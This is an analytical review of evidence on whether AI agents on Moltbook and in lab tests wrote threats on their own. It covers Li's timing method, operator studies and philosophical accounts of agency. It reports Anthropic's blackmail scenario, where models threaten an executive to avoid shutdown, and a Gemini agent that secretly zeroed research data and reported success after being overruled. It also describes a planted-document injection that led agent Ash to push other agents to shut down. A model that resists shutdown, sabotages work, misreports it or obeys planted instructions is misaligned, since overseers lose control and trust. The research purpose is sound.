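Even when read correctly, the 54.8% is reliable only if irregular timing indicates a human. The table shows the results the method would give for five simple posting patterns. The coefficients are calculated from those patterns, not from Li's data.

| Posting pattern | Did a human order the content? | Coefficient | Label under Li's method |
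|---|---|---|---|
| Wakes every 4 hours and always posts | No | Near 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every 4 hours and posts half the time, at random | No | About 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts whenever a randomly timed event occurs | No | About 1 | Borderline |
| Has fifty 4-hour gaps and one 48-hour gap | No | About 1.25 | Human-influenced |
| Posts an ordered attack every 4 hours | Yes | Near 0 | Autonomous |

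The second pattern is probably common, since an agent can check the site without posting. If an agent picks at random which wake-ups to post on, it scores below 0.5 only when it posts on more than three quarters of them. The third pattern shows that 1.0 is a poor cutoff. Purely random timing produces that value in the long run, so an agent that responds to unpredictable events could fall on either side by luck.

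Luck can also make an irregular account look autonomous. An account with five posts has only four gaps between them. If the posts came at random times, the chance of a coefficient below 0.5 would be between one in eight and one in five, depending on which formula Li used for the standard deviation. Li reports that some accounts looked regular over ten days but not over fourteen, as one would expect if some of the regularity was chance.

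The accounts that Li labels autonomous don't fit the four-hour timer well either. They published a median of 11.3 posts a day, but a four-hour timer wakes an agent only six times a day. They may have posted more than once per wake-up or run on faster timers. Some may have been simple scripts.

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, replies to Li and lists ordinary reasons for an agent to post off schedule. Another user may have mentioned the agent, or an outside program may have triggered it. The site may have limited its requests and made it try again later. The operator may have closed a laptop or run out of credit with the model's developer. Lewis concludes that a regular posting pattern can settle whether a post was directed, while an irregular one is only evidence.

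The second half of that seems right, and Zerhoudi and colleagues provide the best evidence for it in *Form Without Function*. They examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their 40-day collection. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, with coefficients well above 0.7, but they were plainly automated. Half the gaps between the busiest agent's 58,995 posts and comments were shorter than about 0.012 seconds, and more than a quarter of all the gaps in the sample were under a second. These agents posted in bursts and then went quiet, which produces a high coefficient even when no person is typing.

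This study looked at the busiest accounts, and its main figures combine posts with comments. Li left out comments, so the study does not directly recalculate Li's percentages. But it shows that a high coefficient is weak evidence of human involvement.

The first half of Lewis's rule can only help tell whether a machine did the posting. An operator can write "attack this person every four hours" into a scheduled job, and the timing will be perfectly regular. Li concedes that operators could imitate the heartbeat by scheduling their prompts but thinks this would be inconvenient, even though it would take only one line in a settings file.

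Lewis's own case studies have the same limit. An agent called eudaemon_0 produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven days, including two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Lewis says that such patterns rule out a human puppeteer. They certainly rule out a human typist. But eudaemon_0 posted mostly about how agents can trust one another, and its job was to build a security tool for that purpose for its operator. The operator may have told it to promote the subject, or it may have drifted there because of its work, and the timestamps can't show which. (Moltbook's test for catching humans briefly suspended this agent for failing to prove that it was an AI.)

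In Li's study, the clearest case of a human directing accounts also had the most mechanical timing. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those collected in the first part of the study, and almost all of their comments with usable timestamps came on a single day. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but admits that this doesn't fit well with their comments being more varied than usual. If Li is right, a human planned this automated activity from start to finish.

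### The shutdown that was supposed to confirm the method

Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the labels against. Neither kind of timing was associated with promotional wording in the posts or with the follower counts and handles of the owners' X accounts. Li takes this as a sign that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human involvement. It also means that neither content nor ownership supports the timing labels.

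The main remaining check was a shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's count, and cancelled every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that humans were closely involved with the irregular accounts.

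The result is much less convincing than it looks. Every agent needed its operator to reconnect it, so an early return mainly shows that the operator was paying attention. An operator who checks Moltbook every hour may still never tell the agent what to post.

Li also explains the restart in two incompatible ways. In most of the paper, Li says the human-influenced accounts came back first. But to explain why the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", because they needed no manual reconnection. If either order would have supported the method, the order is very weak evidence for it. Li also doesn't explain why the paper gives the overall share of irregular accounts as 36.9% in this test and 54.8% everywhere else.

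The most serious problem is that the shutdown makes regular agents look irregular. An agent that posts every four hours and misses 44 hours has one gap of about 48 hours. As the table shows, that single gap among fifty normal ones raises its coefficient from zero to about 1.25. If the agent kept to its four-hour schedule for the rest of the two weeks, it would have about 72 normal gaps but still score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced.

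A careful analysis would remove the shutdown gap before calculating anything. In the methods section, Li reports dropping only gaps shorter than one second. If the shutdown gap stayed in, the method would have mislabelled every four-hourly agent that posted on both sides of the shutdown. Leaving it in could also have produced much of the 87.7%, because accounts that returned within six hours had probably been posting before the shutdown.

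Some of Li's other results fit this suspicion. When Li classified accounts over three-day windows instead of the full two weeks, 39.3% were classified as autonomous between 7 and 10 February, well after the restart, more than twice the headline figure of 15.3%. Short windows are also more affected by chance, so the shutdown gap may not explain the whole difference, but the headline figure clearly depends a great deal on the period chosen.

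It is unclear when Moltbook was offline. In the methods section, Li dates the shutdown from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours, not 44. In the introduction, Li dates the start to 1 February, which would give 44 hours if the time of day was the same. But Lewis quotes agent posts from 1 and 2 February, and Li's count includes 101 comments from the four high-volume accounts on 2 February. Either the site was partly working or some of the dates are wrong. Li has published the analysis code, so someone could rerun the classification with the correct gap removed. Until then, the 15.3% and the 54.8% are best treated as rough descriptions of posting rhythm.

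### Did humans start the viral episodes?

Li applied the same method to six themes that had made headlines: claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism, anti-human manifestos, cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages, and agents' habit of writing about "my human". For each theme, Li found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, classified the account that posted it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

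The consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency themes began with accounts that posted irregularly. The anti-human theme began with an account in the ambiguous range, at 0.881. Li could not classify the accounts behind the other two themes from their timing, but the phrase "my human" echoed a suggestion in Moltbook's own instruction file. Li concludes that none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account and that the manifestos were probably human performances.

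The absence of autonomous accounts among the originators could easily be chance. Li could classify only four of the six originators, and only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time.

Li's verdict on the hostile manifestos depends mainly on the theme's drop from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the restart. Li takes this sevenfold drop to mean that the theme had needed constant human effort. But "my human" also fell nearly fourfold, and Li attributes that to a disruption of the platform's suggestions instead. Many new accounts joined during these weeks and promotional posts became more common, so a theme could have faded for other reasons. The search terms for anti-human content also included the phrase "humans are", which appears in many friendly sentences.

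There is also weak evidence that one of the irregular accounts was automated. Li describes the first post on consciousness as a discussion of "error correction" across several fields, and considers it consistent with careful human writing. This sounds like "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent named Dominus that Lewis cites. If it is the same post, the account was at least partly automated, because Lewis found that on the night of 28 January it published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A person could still have requested the post on consciousness, but its sophistication is not evidence of that, since language models can easily write such posts.

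Stewart's screenshot research is better evidence of human staging than any of the timing results, because he traced particular posts to the accounts behind them. It makes human involvement likely for several of the most famous examples, but it can't show how much of the remaining hostile content humans ordered.

A later study suggests another reason not to treat such posts as representative of AI agents in general. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for posts from April and May that spoke for AI agents as a group and claimed, for instance, that the group had rights or was under threat. Only 26 of the 227 accounts in their main analysis made a strong claim of this kind, and two accounts produced 44% of the claims. These numbers are rough, because an AI model identified the strong claims and a second model confirmed only 19 of 50. Cha and Kim could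 not say why these few accounts wrote this way. Their prompts or their models' training might have led them to, and the posts would look the same in either case. The researchers also could not verify that every account belonged to an agent.

### Can writing style help?

Agents on Moltbook have recognisable styles. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, trained a classifier to identify which of 50 accounts had written a text. It was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit, compared with 2% for random guessing. Topics may explain some of this accuracy, since an account that always writes about trading is easy to identify. With only eight features of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, accuracy fell to 48.6% on Moltbook and 14.7% on Reddit.

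An investigator could use this to look for posts that don't match the rest of an account. If someone normally lets an agent write and then types one angry post by hand, the change might show. Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish Moltbook text from Reddit text, with 95.2% accuracy, which suggests that hand-typed text would often stand out on Moltbook. They warn that the classifier separates those two sites in five matched communities and is not a general detector of AI writing.

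As in the matplotlib case, style is limited evidence here, because a model can write ordered and unordered attacks in the same style, and switching models can change the tone without any new instruction. The classifier recognises accounts without any information about the prompts behind them. Goyal and colleagues had no record of the agents' models, prompts or degree of autonomy, and say they could not separate operators from autonomous agents.

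### What operators say they do

Outsiders can also ask the operators. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 people who ran Moltbook agents and surveyed 53. These people mostly described influencing their agents without dictating posts. They gave their agents books, personal interests, goals and prohibitions, then adjusted these when the output became dull. One said that if his agent became generic he would change something "probably in the seed rather than in single posts". Another wanted reputation points for his agent and "didn't really care too much about what it was saying".

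Of the 53 people surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least once a week. This is a lot of human influence, but most of it would not count as ordering a post. It is also hard to capture with a method that sorts accounts into autonomous and human-influenced, because an operator can change one agent every weekend without altering its timer and leave another untouched for a month while it posts at random times.

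The sample is small and unusual. All the interviewees were men, most worked in technology, and the researchers recruited people whose agents wrote distinctive posts. An operator who had ordered an attack would have little reason to volunteer for an interview, or to mention the attack in one. Moltbook keeps no record of whether operators drafted or edited their agents' posts, so the researchers had no way to check the answers.

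## Why do agents write threats that nobody asked for?

The best evidence comes from laboratory tests, because the researchers wrote every prompt and know that nobody ordered a threat. These tests suggest that a model writes a threat when the facts in its prompt make one an obvious next step and its training hasn't made a better response more likely. The evidence on deployed agents is weaker. Personality files, other users and planted text all change what those agents write, but most studies of these influences measured something milder than threats.

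### The blackmail experiment

In May 2025, Anthropic described a test of Claude Opus 4 in the Claude 4 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). Testers gave the model emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Willison quotes this account in *Agentic Misalignment*.

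Anthropic published a larger study in June 2025, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model named Alex manages email at a fictional company, and its system prompt gives it the goal of serving American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company's new leadership has other priorities, that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day, and that Kyle is having an affair. Alex can send email, and nobody tells it to resist the shutdown or threaten anyone.

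Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reprints typical reasoning from such runs. The model writes that using the affair is "an ethical gray area" that could count as blackmail, but still argues for it because its "primary directive is to serve American interests" and a shutdown would prevent that.

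The scenario combines two pressures, which DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's summary of the study, describes as achieving assigned goals and preserving autonomy. Anthropic also tested each pressure separately. Some models blackmailed Kyle to avoid replacement even when the company shared their goal. In a companion scenario, models leaked confidential documents because their goal conflicted with the company's, although nobody planned to replace them. When the researchers removed both pressures, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

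The researchers then added explicit rules to the prompt, including one against using personal affairs as leverage. Blackmail became much less common, but it did not stop.

### Did the researchers write the ending?

The main objection to the study is that the researchers wrote a story in which blackmail was the one obvious next step. A real inbox contains thousands of dull messages, but this one contained a deadline, a secret and the address of the person with something to hide. A system trained to continue text would naturally continue that story with blackmail. On this view, giving the system this inbox was almost the same as asking it for blackmail.

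Anthropic conceded part of this in the study. The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and it put the important facts close together. Anthropic also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail only because somebody supplied it.

In one version of its experiment, "Agentic Misalignment" asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated. This is the paper's best reply to the objection that the model was just playing along with an obvious exercise, because such a model should have blackmailed him more often when it wrote that it was being evaluated.

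But the researchers sorted these runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed. The model may have been more cautious in the runs where it mentioned testing, and that caution alone would make blackmail less common in them.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) came closer to controlling the belief. They trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, to treat statements in a marked part of its prompt as true. They then told it that the mailbox was a live corporate account. Without this statement, the model blackmailed Kyle in 13 of 120 runs. With it, the count was 8, 13 or 20, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't refute Anthropic's comparison, because this model mentioned a test in only 5 of 120 runs without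 the statement, which left little suspicion to remove.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, also found no clear sign that models behave better when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a fictional research project in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. The samples are tiny and the scenario is different, but these results are a reason not to rely heavily on the 55.1% and 6.5% figures.

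The variety of outcomes is better evidence against the objection. *Thought Branches* (2025) sorts models' replies to the shutdown scenario into six strategies: acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. Blackmail is a prominent option in the story, but a model can also write a farewell note or argue that it is worth keeping.

Training also changes the outcome when the story stays the same. The ordinary Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs. The version that Sutradhar and Roger had trained to accept statements as true did so in 33 of 240, although its extra training had nothing to do with blackmail. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did so in only one of 400 runs, but it may simply have failed to connect the affair with the shutdown.

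In their version of the scenario, Sutradhar and Roger gave the model no goal by default, and the ordinary model still blackmailed Kyle about half the time. The model had 11 emails, up to 22 turns, and tools to list, read and send messages. This result also answers a narrower form of the objection, that the researchers caused the blackmail by giving the model a goal worth protecting.

The critics are right that the 96% figure describes one engineered situation and can't be used to estimate how often office assistants will blackmail people. *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the exact scenarios are unlikely to occur but are "within the realm of possibility". However, the critics are wrong to treat the threats as ordered. The researchers supplied a motive, a means and a target, but nobody asked the models to write threats, and they sometimes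 did so despite a rule against it.

### What the models had not learned

Anthropic's later research supports a version of the critics' point about stories. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it based on what its early training suggested an AI character would do.

They trace this to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which a person asked for something and the model answered without using tools. That was enough for chatbots, but it did not cover an agent that reads a company's email and acts alone. In that setting, the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. That text includes a great deal of science fiction about AIs that behave badly.

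Kutasov and colleagues considered two other explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the model might have picked up a bad habit while learning other skills. They largely rejected both because misbehaviour fell during the later stages of training. Under either explanation, it should have persisted or grown.

The most direct evidence for the story explanation comes from an experiment that changed the AI's name. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to a character called Claude, so the model behaved less well when writing as someone else. This matters for deployed agents because operators routinely give them other names and personalities. But the misbehaviour was still fairly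 common under the name Claude, so the name is only part of the explanation.

The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training. The first three rows of the table show averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers only blackmail, and its training started from a different model, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

| Extra training | Before | After |
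|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 22% | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples with reasoning | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, plus stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

Surprisingly, thousands of examples of refusing almost the same temptation barely helped. They helped far more when the answers explained why the temptation was wrong.

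Another dataset worked as well as the largest set of examples with about 1/28 as much text, even though it contained no scenarios in which an AI faced temptation. It consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem and the assistant answers carefully. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety exercises helped a little, presumably because the exercises then looked more like an agent's work.

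These results show that training can prevent most of this behaviour, at least in the tests. They are weaker evidence about its cause. Stories about kind AIs might reduce blackmail whatever caused it, just as painkillers relieve headaches with different causes. Kutasov and colleagues didn't trace the blackmail to particular science fiction texts, and they say they can't fully explain several of their findings.

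The reasons that models give are also an uncertain guide to why they write threats. *Thought Branches* also describes an experiment that replaced individual sentences in a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether blackmail followed. A model may therefore write that it must survive to serve its goal, even though that sentence does little to produce the threat.

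### A perfect score on an old test

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's announcement of this research, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The Next Web (2026) dates the start of this run to October 2025. Lynch and colleagues also point to substantial progress in the system cards Anthropic has published since the original study.

The scores of the first models in this run are less reliable than those of the later ones. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. It had apparently learned to pass this kind of test without becoming as trustworthy as its score implied.

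Opus 4.5 and later models did not receive that training, so their scores are more informative. But the scenario has been famous since 2025, and newer models may have been trained on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before it was published, so that the models couldn't recognise it. They also say that a score of 0% doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

Lynch and colleagues looked for such situations and found some. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent and had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to describe its internal states. The project lead overruled it. In the clearest run, the agent replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported that everything had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when the lead asked pointed questions. It interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times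 secretly. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though many of them blocked or changed the work and told the team.

None of this was blackmail, and the rates are no more representative than those of 2025. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures and tailored details to the models they tested. Their results do show that models still engaged in misconduct nobody had asked for after one well-known form of it was fixed.

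The improvement also doesn't extend to every developer's models. Sutradhar and Roger published their results for Qwen3.6-27B in November 2026, more than a year after Claude's run of perfect scores began. An operator can download that model and connect it to email, and Anthropic's training would have no effect on what it sends. In the matplotlib case, outsiders don't know which developer's training failed.

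### How much does a personality file matter?

A short instruction can make misconduct more likely without mentioning any particular act. Kutasov and colleagues tested several prompts, one of which included the sentence "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". They report that this prompt increased the rate of misaligned behaviour, but they don't report by how much. An operator who only wants an agent to be persistent could put the same sentence in a SOUL.md file.

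The best experiment on deployed agents is *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, which ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One kept the default settings, and each of the others differed from it in one respect. The study measured how many phrases signaling disagreement each agent wrote per sentence.

| What differed from the default | Number of agents | Contradiction rate |
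|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10.8% |
| Personality file | 4 | 3.2% to 32.7% |
| Model | 4 | 13.6% to 20.2% |
| Operating rules | 4 | 4.8% to 7.0% |

The 32.7% figure is for an agent called Contrarian, whose file describes it as believing that "consensus is where thinking goes to die". It contradicted others about three times as often as the default agent. Oracle was at the other extreme, with instructions to speak rarely, and wrote about nine words at a time.

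The experiment shows that a file can make an agent argue more, but not that a file can make an agent attack someone. The list of phrases includes "I disagree", but also "however", "actually" and "but", which appear in friendly replies too. Contrarian's file was also designed to prevent attacks, with the rule "Never personally attack."

The study also tested only one agent in each setting. The four agents with altered operating rules had the same model and personality file as the default agent, but their contradiction rates were only about half to two thirds of its rate. Two of them were explicitly allowed to express opinions and act on their own judgment, which might be expected to make them argue more. Either the added rules had an odd effect, or similar agents differ a good deal by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain all of Contrarian's result, because the difference is so large, but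 the exact ratio of three to one isn't reliable.

The setup may also exaggerate the influence of the personality files. At each session, these agents received a timed message with the instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". OpenClaw's usual heartbeat message contains no such reminder.

The idea that MJ Rathbun's combative SOUL.md produced the attack on Shambaugh is plausible but untested. A more useful experiment would give many agents the same rejection, vary only the personality file, and count the personal attacks. None of these studies did this.

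### Do agents take after their owners?

An agent's configuration may have only a limited effect on how it behaves. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents on Moltbook never posted in a community matching their own profile, which suggests that an agent's stated interests are a poor guide to where it will post. If configuration had a large effect, one might expect agents to resemble the people who set them up, or at least to fit their own profiles.

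*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared 43 features of their writing, including topics, moral vocabulary, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. Agents that resembled their owners in one respect also tended to resemble them in others, which would be surprising if owners had only configured a few specific traits.

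Both findings can be true. Luo and colleagues ask whether owners who write angrily have agents that write more angrily than other agents. They can, even if those agents post in communities unrelated to their profiles. With over 10,000 owner-agent pairs, the study could also detect quite a weak resemblance. The 97.9% figure partly reflects how agents use Moltbook, where many post in a general community whatever their interests are.

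Luo and colleagues suggest that agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use, because the resemblance also appears among agents without a profile description. But an owner could leave that public description blank and still write at length in the private SOUL.md. The researchers also say that the owners' posts on X predate the agents, which would rule out the agents having influenced the posts. Yet they collected each owner's most recent posts without excluding those written after the agent's creation, so some owners may have been posting about what their agents had said.

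About 35% of the agents in the study publicly revealed sensitive personal information about their owners that was not in their public profiles, including details about their jobs, health and finances. Many agents evidently have access to the kind of material they would need to threaten someone.

An agent can also drift from its configuration in response to an audience, without editing any file. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month and found that their posts matched their stated personas only weakly, and less so the more they interacted. After a post received many upvotes, an agent posted more, and its later content moved further from its persona.

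Hostility also spreads to some extent. According to *MoltNet*, hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies, but the agents rarely escalated a dispute and usually stopped replying instead. Zerhoudi and colleagues likewise classified how comments related to posts and found that only 0.01% of these relations were conflict. A two-day campaign against a named person is therefore unusual for an agent, which makes it more likely that something specific to MJ Rathbun's setup or situation contributed.

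### Orders from strangers

Agents also follow instructions from people who have no authority over them. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look plainly harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent called Ash to give him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a social security number when asked directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it.

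In the most relevant case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for the group's chat server. The document was on an outside website where the researcher could edit it at any time, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The researcher later added "holidays" to the document, including Agents' Security Test Day, when Ash was supposed to try to make other agents shut down.

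The researcher then wrote, "Do you know which day it is? check the constitution". Ash read the document and emailed another agent to manipulate it into shutting down. It also removed several people from the server because the researcher had added them to a list of banned members. Ash shared the constitution with other agents without being asked.

The last human message before that email was a harmless question about the date. The hostile instruction was in a document the agent had fetched, which the researcher could have deleted afterwards. Such a case would be visible in an interaction log only if the log included everything the agent had read.

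Agents on public platforms regularly encounter planted instructions. *When Agents Talk* describes malicious posts with instructions for agents to run commands or install untrusted software, often during ordinary technical discussions. It uses the term "delegated agency" for agents that carry out human instructions through automated systems. The term fits best when the instructions come from the operator, but in Ash's case a stranger had effectively taken over giving them.

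One agent in *Agents of Chaos*, however, refused to forge an email's sender despite several attempts to present the request as a harmless exercise. An owner could also regain control quickly. A researcher spent over an hour persuading Ash that it was obliged to leave the server, and Ash agreed, but a single message from its owner reversed its decision.

One accusation in the study involved no redirection. An owner reminded two agents, Doug and Mira, to check their email and handle the replies. Both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that a researcher who had contacted them both was attempting "social engineering", which means manipulating someone into giving up access or information. Nobody had asked Doug for an opinion of the researcher. The warning was reasonable, since the researcher was testing the agents' defences. But an agent that has,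 as Doug did, an ordinary task, information about a real person and a habit of looking for threats could also make a false accusation.

### Caused, predictable or intended

People who say that an operator "made" an agent write a threat may mean that the configuration caused the threat, that it made the threat predictable, or that the operator intended it, and each claim needs different evidence.

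A configuration caused a threat if the agent would not have written it under some other reasonable configuration. Experiments can test this by changing one thing at a time. Anthropic did so when it removed the goal conflict and the planned replacement, and the blackmail almost disappeared. Experiments can usually give only a probability that the configuration caused the threat in a single incident.

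Suppose an agent with a default personality file attacks a maintainer after one rejection in 10,000, and a combative file raises this to one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Nine out of ten attacks by agents with the combative file would then be due to the file, so the file would probably be the cause of any given attack.

The operator might still have had little reason to expect an attack. Over 100 rejections, the chance of at least one would be about 10%, so most operators with that many rejections would never see one. Over 1,000 rejections, the chance would be about 63%. With the same file, an attack can therefore be unlikely for a hobbyist with one agent and likely for a company with hundreds.

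Predictability also depends on what people know at the time. Few operators in early 2025 would have expected an email assistant to blackmail anyone. Since then, Anthropic has published the scenario and its results, and the matplotlib incident has shown that an agent can attack a real person over rejected code. An operator who writes a combative file today has more warning than MJ Rathbun's operator had.

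Neither kind of evidence can establish intention. Two operators might both tell an agent never to back down, one because they want it to harass people and the other because they want it to stop apologising and finish its work. If their files were identical, their agents would attack equally often. To tell the operators apart, an investigator would need their messages to the agent, or evidence of what they did when they learned of the first attack. Other people's intentions matter too. Ash's email was exactly what the researcher who planted the holiday wanted, and Ash's owner had no part in it.

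## Is an agent that writes a threat acting on its own?

The answer depends on whether "on its own" means that no human ordered the threat (causal independence), that the system chose the threat as a means to a goal it was pursuing (agency), or that the system deserves blame (moral agency). In the laboratory blackmail tests, nobody ordered the threats. Whether the models showed agency depends on which account of agency is right, and they probably don't deserve blame.

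A threat can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the next:

| Who or what makes the threat | Did someone order it? | Does the threatener choose a means to a goal? | Does the threatener deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty billing program threatens a stranger with court over a debt that doesn't exist | No | No | No |
| A dog growls until a visitor backs away | No | Yes | No |
| An employee writes a blackmail letter because her boss told her to | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes |
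| A model in a test threatens to expose an executive's affair | No | Disputed | Probably not |

The employee is still an agent when she follows an order. So we can't tell whether the AI agent had agency just from knowing whether an operator ordered the attack.

### Four accounts of agency

In Anthropic's best-known test, a model named Alex emails Kyle and threatens to expose his affair unless he cancels its shutdown. Philosophers disagree about what would make that email an action, and so about what would count as evidence that it was one.

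The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard view to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Both held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, which typically combines a goal with an idea of how to reach it. Alex's written reasoning fits this view well, since Alex states a goal and a means before writing the email.

For Davidson, however, the goal and the belief must also cause the action in the right way. He gives the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose.

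Something similar could be true of Alex. The shutdown and the affair might lead to blackmail because Alex reasons from them, or because a deadline and a secret resemble the start of a thriller. Removing the shutdown would make blackmail rarer in both cases, so that result can't show which explanation is right. A better experiment would keep the story dramatic but remove the reason for blackmail, for instance by adding an email in which Kyle tells the whole company about the affair. A system that acts for reasons should then stop using the affair as leverage.

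Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves, as an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action explains. A model that explains its email afterwards doesn't show this kind of knowledge, because it can reread the transcript like any outsider. Stronger evidence would be a model saying in advance what it would do and what would change its plan, with experiments proving it right. The sentence-swapping results in *Thought Branches* give a reason to doubt that models have this knowledge, since the self-preservation they wrote about had little effect on whether they went on to blackmail anyone.

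Daniel Dennett's intentional stance avoids most questions about inner causes. On his view, we can appropriately attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. A forecaster who assumed that Alex wanted to survive and serve its goal would have correctly predicted that blackmail almost disappears when nothing threatens either one. The same forecaster would probably not have predicted that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves more in a sabotage test when the scenario gives it another name. Attributing goals to these agents therefore helps predict some of their behaviour, but not all of it.

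The forecasts have to be tested on new cases, because people easily see intentions. Viewers in a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, which the encyclopedia cites, explained the movements of animated shapes in terms of desires and beliefs. Many philosophers reject Dennett's standard as too lenient. They think a system has a desire only if it has an internal state with the right content, however well its behaviour can be predicted.

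In Michael Bratman's planning theory, an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. It settles what to do, guides later choices and helps to organise action over time. A single threatening email is poor evidence of such an intention, since a model can produce one without any lasting plan. The evidence would be stronger if an agent kept to an aim over days and changed its methods when they failed.

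An agent came closer to this in security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to the institute's report, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

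The way these systems store information also supports the view that they plan. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents that keep records of beliefs and desires and use a language model to form plans from them. People ordinarily explain each other's behaviour in similar terms. An OpenClaw agent that writes its next step in a file and reads it at the next heartbeat has something that works like an intention, though a person can change it by editing the file.

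It is unclear how firmly such agents hold to a plan. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent agreed to leave a server after an hour of persuasion, then reversed itself after one message from its owner. The agent might have had no real commitment, or it might have had a firm policy of obeying its owner. To find out, researchers would have to test whether it still obeyed its owner when other people pushed harder.

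Minimal accounts of agency require much less. Bacteria reliably avoid harmful substances, and some philosophers count this as agency although bacteria presumably have no thoughts. Roughly, such accounts require a unified system, distinct from its surroundings, that acts according to its own goals or norms, but it doesn't have to be conscious. The evidence would be that the system corrects itself when something disrupts what it is doing, as MJ Rathbun did when it deleted a comment with a bad link and reposted it.

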